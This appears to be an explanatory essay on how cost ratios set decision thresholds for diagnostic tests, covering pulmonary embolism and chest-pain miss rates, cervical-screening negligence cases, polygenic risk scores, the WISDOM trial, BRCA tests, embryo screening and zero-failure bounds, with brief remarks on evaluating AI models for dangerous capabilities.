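A health-technology text from National Academies Press describes an exercise test that would put a patient's probability of disease at 98% if abnormal and 76% if normal. A doctor who would treat the patient at either probability has no reason to order the test. The Galleri blood test has a similar problem at low probabilities. A "no signal" result lowered a participant's one-year cancer risk from 1.55% to 1.08%, so it could justify skipping further investigation only if missing a cancer was between about 64 and 91 times as harmful as investigating unnecessarily. If a missed cancer was less harmful than that, the participant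 could have skipped investigation without taking the test, and if it was more harmful, the participant should still be investigated despite the result.

### Measuring net benefit

Different patients have different cost ratios, and a hospital choosing a test has to serve all of them. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, deals with this by calculating a test's value over a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

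net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold, which equals 1/*L*. The formula counts the true cases that the test finds and subtracts the false alarms, after shrinking each false alarm to its cost relative to a miss. The result is in units of true cases found. For the laboratory test, with a base rate of 10%, the net benefit per 100 people is:

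| Threshold | *L* | Use the test | Act on everyone | Act on nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −1.0 | −80 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the test is as good as finding seven cases in every 100 people with no false alarms. Acting on everyone is better than testing if the threshold is 1%, and acting on nobody is better if it is 50%. Testing is the best of the three options at any threshold between 2.4%, the patient's risk after a negative result, and 47%, the risk after a positive one. This agrees with the rule that a test is useful only if its result could change the decision.

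Ordinary measures of accuracy leave out the cost of a missed case. The paper *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men by risk, but its probabilities were somewhat off. A doctor can't tell from those two facts which model would lead to better decisions.

### The risks that emergency doctors accept

A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can kill, but the scan that finds it and the drugs that treat it also do some harm. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites a calculation by Pauker and Kassirer's method that put the testing threshold at a 1.8% probability of a clot. Below that, doctors should not order the usual blood test, D-dimer, because a positive result would require a scan that is more likely to harm the patient than to help. A threshold of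 1.8% implies that failing to investigate a real clot is about 55 times as bad as investigating a patient who has none.

To find patients below this threshold, Kline and colleagues developed a checklist of eight items, including age under 50, a pulse under 100 and no recent surgery. Among low-risk patients who met all eight, 1.4% had a clot. That is below the 1.8% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%, so the true risk could be above it.

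*Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score* set 2% as the highest acceptable risk after testing, then worked backwards to find which patients a negative D-dimer blood test could clear. With a cut-off of 1.0 microgram per millilitre, the test had a negative likelihood ratio of 0.08, which is low enough for patients whose risk starts at up to 20%. With a stricter cut-off that depends on age, the ratio was 0.01, which is low enough for patients starting at up to 65%. Patients above 65% need a scan whatever the blood test shows. These groups apply the formula for the required likelihood ratio, so the doctor only has to remember which cut-off goes with which group.

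For chest pain, the risk doctors say they would accept differs from the calculated threshold. The risk in question is that a patient sent home has an acute coronary syndrome, which means a heart attack or the unstable angina that often precedes one. Alley and Mahler (2015) report a calculation by Kline and colleagues that accepts a risk of 2%, the point at which further testing does at least as much harm as good. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites a survey in which emergency doctors would tolerate less than 1%. MDedge reports that experienced emergency doctors at two Boston hospitals gave figures between 1% and 5%, and a narrow majority chose 1–2%. Accepting a 5% risk implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as unnecessary further testing, while accepting only 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad, so these doctors' views of how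 bad a miss is differed by up to a factor of about five.

In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians set 1–2% as the acceptable rate of serious cardiac events within 30 days, as Grock, Celedon and Hsiao note in a letter. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, report a survey from earlier that year in which most clinicians were uneasy about discharging patients even at very low risk. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the survey to see whether the guideline had changed clinicians' views. They warn that accepting only a very low risk can also harm patients, because those who stay in hospital unnecessarily can catch infections, fall, or have procedures they didn't need.

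Dutch family doctors may hold two different standards for acute chest pain. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that they wanted to miss only 0.1–1.0% of cases but would accept at most 25–50 unnecessary referrals. If the second figure means unnecessary referrals for each real case found, it implies that a 2–4% chance of disease justifies referral, a threshold several times looser than the first.

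"Miss rate" can mean either a false-negative rate or a residual risk. An older study found that hospitals sent home 2–4% of patients with acute coronary syndromes, and writers often compare this false-negative rate with Kline's 2%, which is a residual risk. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have the condition, and discharges 500 people, including 2 of those 100. Its false-negative rate is 2% (2 of 100), but the residual risk among the people it sent home is 0.4% (2 of 500). A hospital that treated the two measures as equivalent would therefore set the wrong threshold.

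### "Absolute confidence" in a cervical slide

English and Irish courts have ruled on how sure a laboratory worker must be before calling a cervical smear negative. In *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered the cases of three women whose smears a Kent hospital had reported as negative. All three developed cancer and had hysterectomies.

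The court accepted that even the best laboratories miss some cases. Under national standards at the time, the first screener was expected to detect 85–95% of abnormal smears. The judges therefore asked what was on the slide, whether a reasonably careful screener could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who did see it could have treated the slide as negative. According to HSJ's *Legal briefing*, they concluded that a competent screener would have passed these slides to a supervisor. The case became known for the standard of "absolute confidence", under which a screener with any doubt should not report a negative.

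*Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reports that the Department of Health backed the appeal because it feared that courts would demand unattainable accuracy. The Independent reported fears that laboratories would protect themselves by sending more women for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix in which doctors may also remove tissue.

Twenty years later, the same argument arose in Ireland. CervicalCheck, the national screening programme, had audited the old slides of women who developed cervical cancer but had not told many of them what it found. This became public in 2018 through the case of one of these women, Vicky Phelan, and an official inquiry found serious gaps in how the programme was run. Ruth Morrissey had negative results in 2009 and 2012 and was diagnosed with cancer in 2014. The audit found both results incorrect. *Morrissey v Health Service Executive*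 (2020), the Irish Supreme Court's judgment in her case, records that the programme had the audit results by 2015 and that she learned of them only in mid-2018, when she asked.

The High Court awarded the Morrisseys about €2.1 million in 2019, applying the English standard. Doctors' organisations reacted with alarm. In his *Statement from RCSI President Mr Kenneth Mealy on judgment* (2019), the head of Ireland's surgical college pointed out that false positives also harm patients, who may be treated for lesions that would never have hurt them. A barrister for one of the laboratories told the Supreme Court that the standard would mean more false positives and repeat tests, The Irish Times reported in *People screening for cancer should not be ‘frightened of the courts’*.

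The Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in March 2020. Chief Justice Frank Clarke said the phrase "absolute confidence" may have caused "more confusion than clarity", according to The Irish Times' *Court rejects fears it has created new health screening standard*. But all the relevant witnesses had agreed that a screener should not clear a slide if she had any doubt about it. The standard therefore came from the profession, and British screening had remained workable under it.

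Reilly's *In pursuit of absolute confidence* (2020) reports that the High Court judge treated the two slides differently. The judge found that a competent screener should have seen the abnormal cells on the 2009 slide. He accepted that a careful screener could have missed those on the 2012 slide, but still held the laboratory negligent because it had not properly checked whether the sample was adequate. So the standard did not make every false negative a case of negligence, which its critics had feared it would.

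The cost ratio, *L*, helps explain how such a strict standard can work. A screener in doubt passes the slide to a supervisor, who may pass it to a pathologist, and the usual outcome is a repeat smear or a referral to a specialist rather than surgery. If a second look costs a thousandth of what a missed cancer costs, a screener should ask for one whenever she thinks the chance of abnormality is above 0.1%, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by "any doubt". The critics' worry would be justified if each doubt led directly to an invasive procedure, because *L* would then be much smaller.

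A screener can have no doubt and still be wrong. Reilly quotes Cliona Murphy, who chaired Ireland's Institute of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, as objecting to the judgment's use of "the all-clear" because it encourages a "myth of medical certainty". She seems right, because the standard governs what screeners do about the cells they see or ought to see, while a woman's residual risk also comes from abnormal cells that never reached the slide.

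### When people disagree about the costs

The rule can help even when nobody knows *L*. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that in most applications the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one cannot be measured. But people who skip the calculation still use a cost ratio, as the Boston doctors did, and working out the break-even value often narrows the dispute. For the woman with the 2.4% risk it is 40.5, so someone who thinks *L* is 5 and someone who thinks it is 30 can agree to take no further action. They would need to settle their difference only if the break-even value lay between their estimates.

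The objection that the costs fall on different people is harder to answer. A doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack may be sued, while one who admits a healthy patient will rarely be sued if that patient catches an infection in the hospital. This could partly explain why emergency doctors want a stricter bar than Kline's calculation supports. For AI, the imbalance probably runs the other way. The developer bears most of the cost of a delay, and outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model, so a developer that counts only its own costs will set the bar too low. The formula can be used to calculate how much this matters, but not to decide whose costs should count. Courts, regulators and professional bodies have to decide that, preferably before the result is in.

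The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists can't just report the evidence without weighing the consequences of mistakes, as some people think they should. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. One of his examples is a negative finding: people should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

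Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people weigh the consequences of error for themselves. One laboratory finding may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of confidence could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this objection and held that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists do accept hypotheses, but by standards that come from the search for truth and not from the practical consequences.

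Jeffrey's advice works well when a laboratory can report a residual risk of 2.4% and leave the choice to the patient. It works less well for a cervical screener, who has to put the slide in a category before anyone can calculate a probability. Heather Douglas made a similar point in 2000 about studies in which pathologists looked for tumours in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin. Experts disagreed about some borderline slides, and calling doubtful slides negative would make the chemical look safer. Levi's reply doesn't help the screener much either, because when she calls a slide negative, in practice nobody follows the woman up. It therefore seems best for scientists to report probabilities where they can and, where they must use a label, to state how much worse they considered a missed case than a false alarm.

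### When a miss would be catastrophic

If a miss could kill a great many people, *L* may be so large that no test could meet the bar. Suppose *L* is one million and the risk before the test is 1%. The required negative likelihood ratio is then about 0.0001, so the test could miss at most one case in 10,000. Nobody could check such a miss rate without tens of thousands of known cases, and there are none for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about AI benchmarks. If the harmful behaviour is rare enough, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence that a high cost ratio requires, so other kinds of evidence are needed.

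The rule still allows reassurance, though some people fault it for seeming to forbid it. It implies only that this test isn't enough by itself. Other evidence can lower the risk before the test. For instance, if a disease requires a gene that the patient doesn't have, she can ignore the disease however harmful a missed case would be.

The rule does break down if someone treats the cost of a miss as infinite. The threshold is then zero, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify any precaution with a finite cost. Since almost any activity carries some tiny chance of catastrophe, including many precautions, an infinite cost would give no guidance about which to choose. A person who says that a harm is "unacceptable at any probability" has to put some finite number on it before the calculation can help. (Several AI developers use precautionary rules instead, which keep safeguards on when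 they can't rule a capability out.)

### Making a miss less costly

A later chance to catch the disease reduces the expected harm of a miss. Suppose *L* is 99 for the woman with the negative blood test, so her threshold is 1% and she should have the scan. Her clinic then offers a check-up in six months that would catch 80% of missed cases early enough to prevent harm. This cuts the expected harm of a miss to a fifth, so *L* falls to about 20 and the threshold rises to 4.8%. Her 2.4% risk is now low enough for her to skip the scan, although neither the blood test nor her result has changed. However, the check-up is a burden on all 830 people with negative results.

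An article in ACEP Now proposes that emergency doctors use risk scores for chest pain to decide how closely to follow patients up, rather than whom to send home. Its author reports that his hospital, which has well-organised follow-up, directly discharges more than 85% of chest-pain patients whose blood tests show no heart damage, without apparent harm. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

Cervical screening also depends on repetition, since a slow-growing abnormality that one smear misses may show up on the next. How much this reduces the harm of a miss depends on how likely the later test is to find what the earlier one missed. Morrissey had a second smear three years after the first, and the laboratory also reported it as negative. Repeat testing also doesn't help if the patient doesn't come back, or if she ignores new symptoms because her first result was negative.

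Like a check-up, safeguards on an AI model can limit the harm from a missed case. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help create new biological weapons, a filter that blocks most dangerous requests will prevent some of the resulting harm. The developer can then reasonably accept a weaker test, provided that the filter works against the people most likely to misuse the model and stays on after the result. If the developer removes the filter because of the negative result, a miss would do more harm, so the test has to meet the original, higher standard.

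## What a polygenic score that is not high tells a person

For type 2 diabetes, the eMERGE network reports a high risk only for people whose polygenic scores are in the top 2%. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) calculates that this cut-off misses more than nine in ten of the people who will develop the disease. Most participants who will develop diabetes would therefore be told that they are "not at high risk". Scores for most other common diseases also miss the great majority of future patients, because those patients' scores are much like everyone else's.

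### Two overlapping bell curves

To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of many thousands of people with and without a disease. They look for genetic variants that are slightly more common in people with the disease, and weight each one by how strongly it is associated with the disease. A person's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the number of copies of the variant she carries (none, one or two). If three variants had weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and she carried two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third, her score would be 0.22. Real scores include from a few hundred to a few million variants.

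Almost everyone has some variants that raise risk and some that lower it, so few people have extreme totals. On a graph, the scores of people who stay healthy form a bell curve. The scores of people who later fall ill form a second curve of the same width, a little further to the right. Hingorani puts the distance between the two averages at 0.4 standard deviations for a typical polygenic score.

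A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, and for men's height it is about 7 cm. In height, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations would therefore mean that men who later had heart attacks were about 3 cm taller, on average, than men who didn't. That difference would be too small to justify telling a man who isn't tall not to worry about his heart.

The gap is small because each common variant has only a tiny effect. Age, smoking, rare mutations and luck also affect who falls ill, and the score includes none of them.

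### How far "not high" lowers the risk

Researchers can compare scores by setting each cut-off so that it flags 5% of the people who stay healthy, then measuring the share of people who later develop the disease that it flags. This share is the DR5, the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. A random score would have a DR5 of 5%. Hingorani calls a DR5 of 15% poor and one of 80% good.

*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) used figures from a public catalogue to estimate the DR5 of 926 scores for 310 diseases. DR5 is the share of future patients a score detects at a 5% false-positive rate. The median was 11%, so a typical score misses 89% of future patients at that rate. The middle half of the estimates lay between 8% and 18%. Scores for a few autoimmune diseases perform much better because some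 of the variants involved have large effects.

These figures are conversions from other statistics, and the median depends somewhat on which statistic the original researchers published. It was 8–9% when they reported odds ratios or hazard ratios and 14–19% when they reported overall measures of ranking accuracy. So 11% may be a little too low or too high, but no figure in that range would make a good test.

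Suppose 1,000 people are tested with a typical polygenic score for a disease that 10% of them will develop. The score flags 11 of the 100 people who will develop the disease and 45 of the 900 who will not. The other 944 people get a "not high" result, and 89 of them, or 9.4%, will develop the disease. The result therefore lowers their estimated risk only from 10% to 9.4%. Its negative likelihood ratio is 0.94, very close to 1, the value at which a result gives no information. If the score had detected 80% of future patients at the same 5% false-positive rate (a DR5 of 80%), a "not high" result would have lowered the risk to 2.3%.

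A drop that small almost never changes what someone should do. It could justify deciding not to act only for a person who thinks a missed case is between 9 and 9.6 times as bad as needless action.

### "Not high" and "very low"

The 944 people with a "not high" result have very different scores. On the same two curves, their risks are roughly as follows, with positions counted among people who stay healthy:

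| Position on the score | Likelihood ratio | Risk, if 10% before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 0.32 | 3.4% |
| Lowest 5% | 0.41 | 4.3% |
| Lowest 20% | 0.54 | 5.6% |
| Everyone below the cut-off ("not high") | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| Between the 90th and 95th centiles (also "not high") | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| Above the cut-off ("high") | 2.2 | 20% |

Someone with a score in the lowest 5% has less than half the average risk, which might be enough to change a decision. But "not high" also includes people whose scores indicate above-average risk. On these curves, that begins at about the 58th centile, so nearly four people in ten get a negative result even though their score is, if anything, a reason for more concern.

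Real diseases follow the same pattern. Hingorani and colleagues give the average 50-year-old a 5% risk of developing coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, over the next ten years. For the fifth of people with the lowest scores, the risk is 2.4%. A 50-year-old woman's ten-year risk of breast cancer is about 2.4%, compared with 1.4% in the lowest fifth. In 2023, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) warned doctors that a low polygenic score does not rule out a significant risk of disease.

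An eMERGE participant whose score is below the cut-off usually can't tell how far below. According to Hingorani, the network gives a numerical risk only for breast cancer and coronary disease, where it combines the score with other risk factors.

### Why published figures look better

Papers on polygenic scores seldom report how many future patients a score misses. Many report an odds ratio instead, often the odds of disease among people with the highest scores divided by the odds among people with the lowest. Hingorani and colleagues show how much this ratio depends on the groups compared. For a coronary disease score with a DR5 of 12%, the ratio is 13 between the top and bottom 1%, 7 between the top and bottom 5%, and 3 between the top and bottom quarter.

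An odds ratio of 13 compares only people at the two extremes of the score and leaves out the 98% in between. Most future patients come from this middle group because it is so much larger, even though each person's risk is only moderate. To reach a DR5 of 80%, a score would need an odds ratio of about 2,300 between its top and bottom fifths, compared with 3 for a typical score.

Hingorani found the same omission in a graph from Genomics Ltd, a British company that sells polygenic scores. The graph showed breast cancer rates for women in the highest 3% of scores, the lowest 3% and the middle 20%, and the three lines were far apart. He calculated that women in the highest 3% would account for 10% of all breast cancers, while women left out of the graph would account for 72%.

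Odds ratios can also make small improvements look large. Researchers who updated a coronary score in 2023 reported that its odds ratio per standard deviation had risen from 1.49 to 1.73, an increase they called significant. Hingorani converts this to a rise in DR5 from 11% to 14%. For someone with a 10% risk beforehand, a "not high" result would mean a risk of 9.1% on the new score and 9.4% on the old one.

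### Different scores for the same person

Companies and research groups use different scores for the same disease, so a person's result can depend on whose test she takes. In *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues (2024) calculated 48 scores for each of 171,095 Americans. Across the whole group, 46 of the scores predicted heart disease about equally well. Yet 20% of participants were in the top 5% on at least one of these scores and in the bottom 5% on another. The scores' agreement about individuals was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

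Two scores can perform equally well overall but give the same person different results because each captures only a small part of the risk. Hingorani suspects that the millions of variants with tiny, uncertain effects add mostly noise, which differs from one score to the next.

The 20% figure probably overstates the disagreement a customer choosing between two good tests would find. With 46 scores, a person has many chances to land at both extremes. The standard for "equally well" was also loose. In the study's preprint, *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, the researchers added each score to a model that already included age and sex, and counted scores as equivalent if the models' accuracy differed by less than 0.02. But a polygenic score typically improves the accuracy of a clinical model by only 0.01 to 0.03, according to the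 review *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease*, so a weak score and a fairly strong one could both pass. With a stricter margin of 0.005, five scores remained and their agreement rose to 0.73, partly because some came from the same research groups. Even at that level of agreement, someone near the cut-off could be "high" on one test and "not high" on another.

One way to choose between scores is to test them on people known to have had the disease. *Evaluating Individual Level Performance of Polygenic Risk Scores* proposes using a group of 1,184 patients who developed coronary disease before age 55 although their clinical risk had looked low. Inherited risk probably explains many of these cases, so a good score should give these patients high results. Some may have fallen ill for other reasons, which would make a score look worse than it is.

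Ancestry also matters, because researchers built most coronary scores from the DNA of people of European descent. *Polygenic prediction of coronary heart disease among 130,000 Mexican adults* tested eight of these scores in Mexico City and found odds ratios of 1.05 to 1.29 per standard deviation. On the bell-curve model, these correspond to a DR5 of about 5.5% to 8%, and at the lower end a "not high" result is almost no reason for reassurance.

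### Adding the score to other risk factors

Defenders of polygenic scores reply that hardly anyone proposes to use them alone. They want doctors to combine the score with factors such as age, family history and blood pressure, then use the combined risk to decide who needs treatment or how often to screen.

Adding a polygenic score to the usual risk factors improves prediction of heart disease only a little. *Polygenic risk and incident coronary heart disease in a large multiethnic cohort* followed 63,070 people for up to 15 years. A standard risk calculator ranked someone who developed heart disease above someone who didn't 74.7% of the time, and adding a commercial polygenic score raised this to 75.1%. Hingorani and colleagues reanalysed a study of heart attacks and strokes in which the usual risk factors identified 60% of future patients. Adding polygenic scores increased this to 61% and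 slightly reduced false alarms. If everyone above the risk cut-off took statins, doctors would have to test 5,882 people's DNA to prevent one more heart attack or stroke.

Defenders of the score can point to a better use of it in the same study. Calculating it only for people whose risk was already borderline would prevent 1,029 heart attacks and strokes per 100,000 people, compared with 957 without any genetic test. Hingorani and colleagues respond that giving statins to the whole group would prevent 1,600. This is true on the study's assumptions, but about 73,000 more people would have to take the drug. Hingorani favours offering preventive drugs to everyone above a certain age, so he has less use for any test that sorts people by risk.

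Genomics Ltd funded a pilot study of combined scores in 836 people at British health checks. The combined score left 90% of them on the same side of the threshold for statins, moved about 5% above it and moved 5% below. The last group, roughly 40 people, no longer qualified for the drug because of a low score. Their combined risk estimate was probably more accurate than the old one, but only slightly.

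### The WISDOM trial

The best evidence for the defenders comes from breast screening. In the WISDOM trial, Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on their own risk, and followed them for a median of 5.1 years. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* reported the results in December 2025.

For the risk-based group, the researchers combined a polygenic score with nine genes that can greatly raise the risk of breast cancer and with a clinical model that includes age, family history and breast density. They then sorted the women into four categories:

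| Category | Women | Advice | Invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3,716 | No mammograms yet | 169 |
| Average | 8,796 | A mammogram every two years | 233 |
| Elevated | 1,121 | A mammogram every year | 428 |
| Highest | 291 | A mammogram or MRI scan every six months, alternating | 1,279 |

Women in their forties with a five-year risk below 1.3% were in the lowest category and were to wait until their risk reached that level or they turned 50. This is a sounder basis for waiting than a "not high" score, because the researchers recalculated each woman's overall risk every year and compared it with a fixed threshold.

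The trial's main safety measure was the rate of cancers at stage IIB or worse, which are large or have begun to spread. The rate was 30.0 per 100,000 woman-years in the risk-based group (21 cancers) and 48.0 in the annual group (31 cancers). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 40.2 fewer to 4.1 more. The researchers had decided in advance to call the risk-based approach safe if they could rule out an excess of 50. That margin was generous, since it would have more than doubled the annual group's rate, but the result would also have met a much stricter one.

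Risk-based screening did not achieve its other main aim, reducing biopsies. The risk-based group had 1,029 and the annual group had 943, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many women also didn't follow their schedules. Adherence was 45–60% in the early years and 20–30% later. Women told to wait often had mammograms anyway, while women in the annual group skipped them. The researchers recorded about 43 mammograms per 100 women a year in the risk-based group and 47 in the annual group, where the schedule called for 100. Some mammograms must have gone unreported, but screening in the two groups was clearly much more similar than the researchers intended. If deferring mammograms does harm, this similarity would have hidden some of it.

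WISDOM offers the 3,716 low-risk women only limited reassurance. They had the lowest cancer rate, though partly because they were all under 50. Advising them to wait did not lead to a noticeable excess of late-stage cancers in the risk-based group as a whole, but the trial can't show what would have happened if they had all followed the advice. Even at the average rate for the risk-based group, only about six of them would have developed a late-stage cancer in five years, so a rise to nine or ten could easily have been mistaken for chance. The annual group took no genetic tests, so researchers can't identify exactly which of its women would have been in the lowest-risk category for comparison.

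The trial provides even less evidence about the polygenic score alone. Esserman and colleagues report that the score changed the risk category of 10–14% of women, so the clinical model and the nine genes determined the category for the rest. Fiscalini and colleagues (2026) report in *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* that 23% of the risk-based group never completed the genetic test. To isolate the score's contribution, researchers would need a third group of women whose screening schedules were based on the same assessment without the score.

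People with a stake in the result have read it in opposite ways. The University of California, San Francisco, which coordinated the trial, announced in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025) that individualised screening can "lower the chance of more advanced cancers". The confidence interval doesn't support that claim, since it includes the possibility of no difference. The Society of Breast Imaging, whose members read mammograms, called the trial "contaminated and underpowered" and still recommends annual screening from 40. AuntMinnie's *Study highlights risk-based breast cancer screening; ACR responds* reports that the American College of Radiology also saw no reason to change policy.

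An editorial by Nancy Baxter and Kelly-Anne Phillips, published with the trial, seems to fit the evidence best. Springer Medicine quotes them as saying that WISDOM "increases confidence in the safety and feasibility" of the approach, but that the approach's effectiveness "remains uncertain" because so many women did not follow the advice. MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, should report results in 2027.

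### A BRCA test that covers only some variants

A single harmful variant in the gene BRCA1 or BRCA2 greatly raises a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A test for these variants therefore has little in common with a polygenic score, and a positive result is a serious warning. A negative result can still give almost no information if the test looks for only a few of the variants.

In 2018 the FDA allowed the consumer genetics company 23andMe to sell a test for three BRCA variants, out of more than a thousand known to be harmful. The three are found mainly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. The agency warned that a negative result did not rule out the others. A year later, researchers at Invitae, a company that sold more complete tests, reported that the three-variant test would have missed nearly 90% of the BRCA carriers among its patients. Invitae had a commercial reason to publicise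 this, but a high miss rate was predictable from the list of variants. In 2023 the FDA cleared a version covering 44 variants, which still leaves out most of those known to be harmful.

How much a negative result should reassure a customer depends heavily on her ancestry. Suppose that one in 40 Ashkenazi women carries a harmful variant and that the three-variant test finds 90% of these carriers. A negative result lowers a woman's chance of being a carrier from 2.5% to about 0.26%, so it is very good evidence that she isn't one. If one in 400 women in some other group is a carrier and the test finds only 5% of them, a negative result lowers the chance from 0.25% to about 0.24%.

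Family history can make the same negative result even more misleading. If a woman's mother carries a variant that the test doesn't cover, the woman has a 50% chance of having inherited it, both before and after a negative result. She needs a test for her mother's variant. Having no family history isn't very reassuring either. In WISDOM, 30% of the women with one of the most dangerous variants reported no relatives with breast cancer.

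Even a complete BRCA test can't rule out breast cancer, because most women who develop it have no harmful BRCA variant. Of the WISDOM participants who completed the gene test, 97% had no harmful variant in any of the nine genes, so a negative result left a woman's risk close to average.

### "Low-risk" embryos

Some companies now calculate polygenic scores for embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), so that parents can choose one with a lower predicted risk of disease. Professional bodies have mostly opposed this. In 2024 the ACMG advised against offering it as a clinical service yet, because its benefits are unproven. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) has backed the position of Europe's human geneticists, who in 2021 called the practice unproven and unethical.

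Companies that sell polygenic embryo screening, such as Orchid and Herasight, have an interest in defending it, but their main argument has some merit. Parents with several viable embryos have to choose one anyway, and the embryo with the lowest score should do better on average than one picked at random. Herasight also says it has checked its scores by comparing siblings, the relevant comparison for parents choosing among their own embryos.

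Todd Lencz, Shai Carmi and colleagues, academic researchers with no product to sell, partly supported the argument in a 2021 paper in *eLife*. They modelled two ways of choosing embryos. Rejecting only those with very high scores reduced the risk of disease very little, while choosing the lowest-scoring embryo reduced it considerably more. This follows from the bell curves, because an embryo whose score is merely "not high" still has a risk of 9.4% if the average is 10%, as with adults.

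Choosing the lowest-scoring of several embryos makes more difference, though less than choosing the lowest scorer among unrelated people would, because siblings' scores vary only about 70% as much as strangers'. With a typical score and five embryos, the lowest scorer will be about 0.8 standard deviations below the family's average. If an average embryo in the family has a 10% risk, this one has a risk of about 7.4%. With only two embryos, the risk is about 8.7%. These estimates assume that the score works as well within families as between them, which it often doesn't, and that the chosen embryo leads to a birth. A different embryo might also have scored lowest on another company's test.

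Parents who are going through IVF anyway may reasonably think that a reduction of two or three percentage points is worth having, but it does not make the child safe from the disease. "Low risk" here means low compared with the other embryos, and average risk differs between families. If the disease is common among both parents' relatives and their average embryo has a 20% risk, the lowest scorer of five has a risk of about 15%. That is well below the average for their embryos but still one and a half times an average child's risk.

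## What a run of tests without a failure can rule out

Researchers can measure how many future patients a polygenic score misses because thousands of people develop heart disease or breast cancer. When failures are very rare or have never happened, testers may have none to count. A surgeon may have done 20 operations of a new kind without a death, or a developer may have sent 520 harmful requests to an AI model and seen it refuse every one. The observed failure rate is zero in both cases, but the true rate could easily be higher, and how much higher it could be depends on the number of trials.

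### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each operation carries the same chance *p* of a death and that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. Each patient survives with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* patients in a row survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 14%, the surgeon would get through 20 operations without a death only about 5% of the time. By convention, statisticians rule out "with 95% confidence" any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

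(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the zero-failure bound. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients or who read a paper reporting no complications.

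| Trials without a failure | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

So the surgeon can't rule out a death rate of one in eight, and the AI model might still comply with one harmful request in 174. Halving either upper limit takes twice as many trials without a failure.

The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. If the operation kills 1% of patients at other hospitals, 20 operations without a death are no reason to expect 13.9% of this surgeon's patients to die. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an older operation kills 10% of patients. A hospital that took 13.9% as the new operation's death rate would stay with the old one, even though 20 survivors out of 20 are, if anything, evidence for the new one. The paper recommends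 stating what was already known about the risk and updating it with the results, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Claiming to know nothing beforehand doesn't settle the estimate, since two standard ways of representing complete ignorance give expected death rates of 4.5% and 2.4% after 20 survivors.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together also exaggerates the risk. Suppose a machine has two parts, and engineers have tested each 300 times without a failure. Each part has a 95% bound of 1%, but the 95% bound for the whole machine is still about 1%, not 2%. If the two failure rates added up to 2%, all 600 tests would be clean only 0.25% of the time, which is a far stricter standard than the 5% that a 95% bound uses.

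### Bounding a rate and changing a belief

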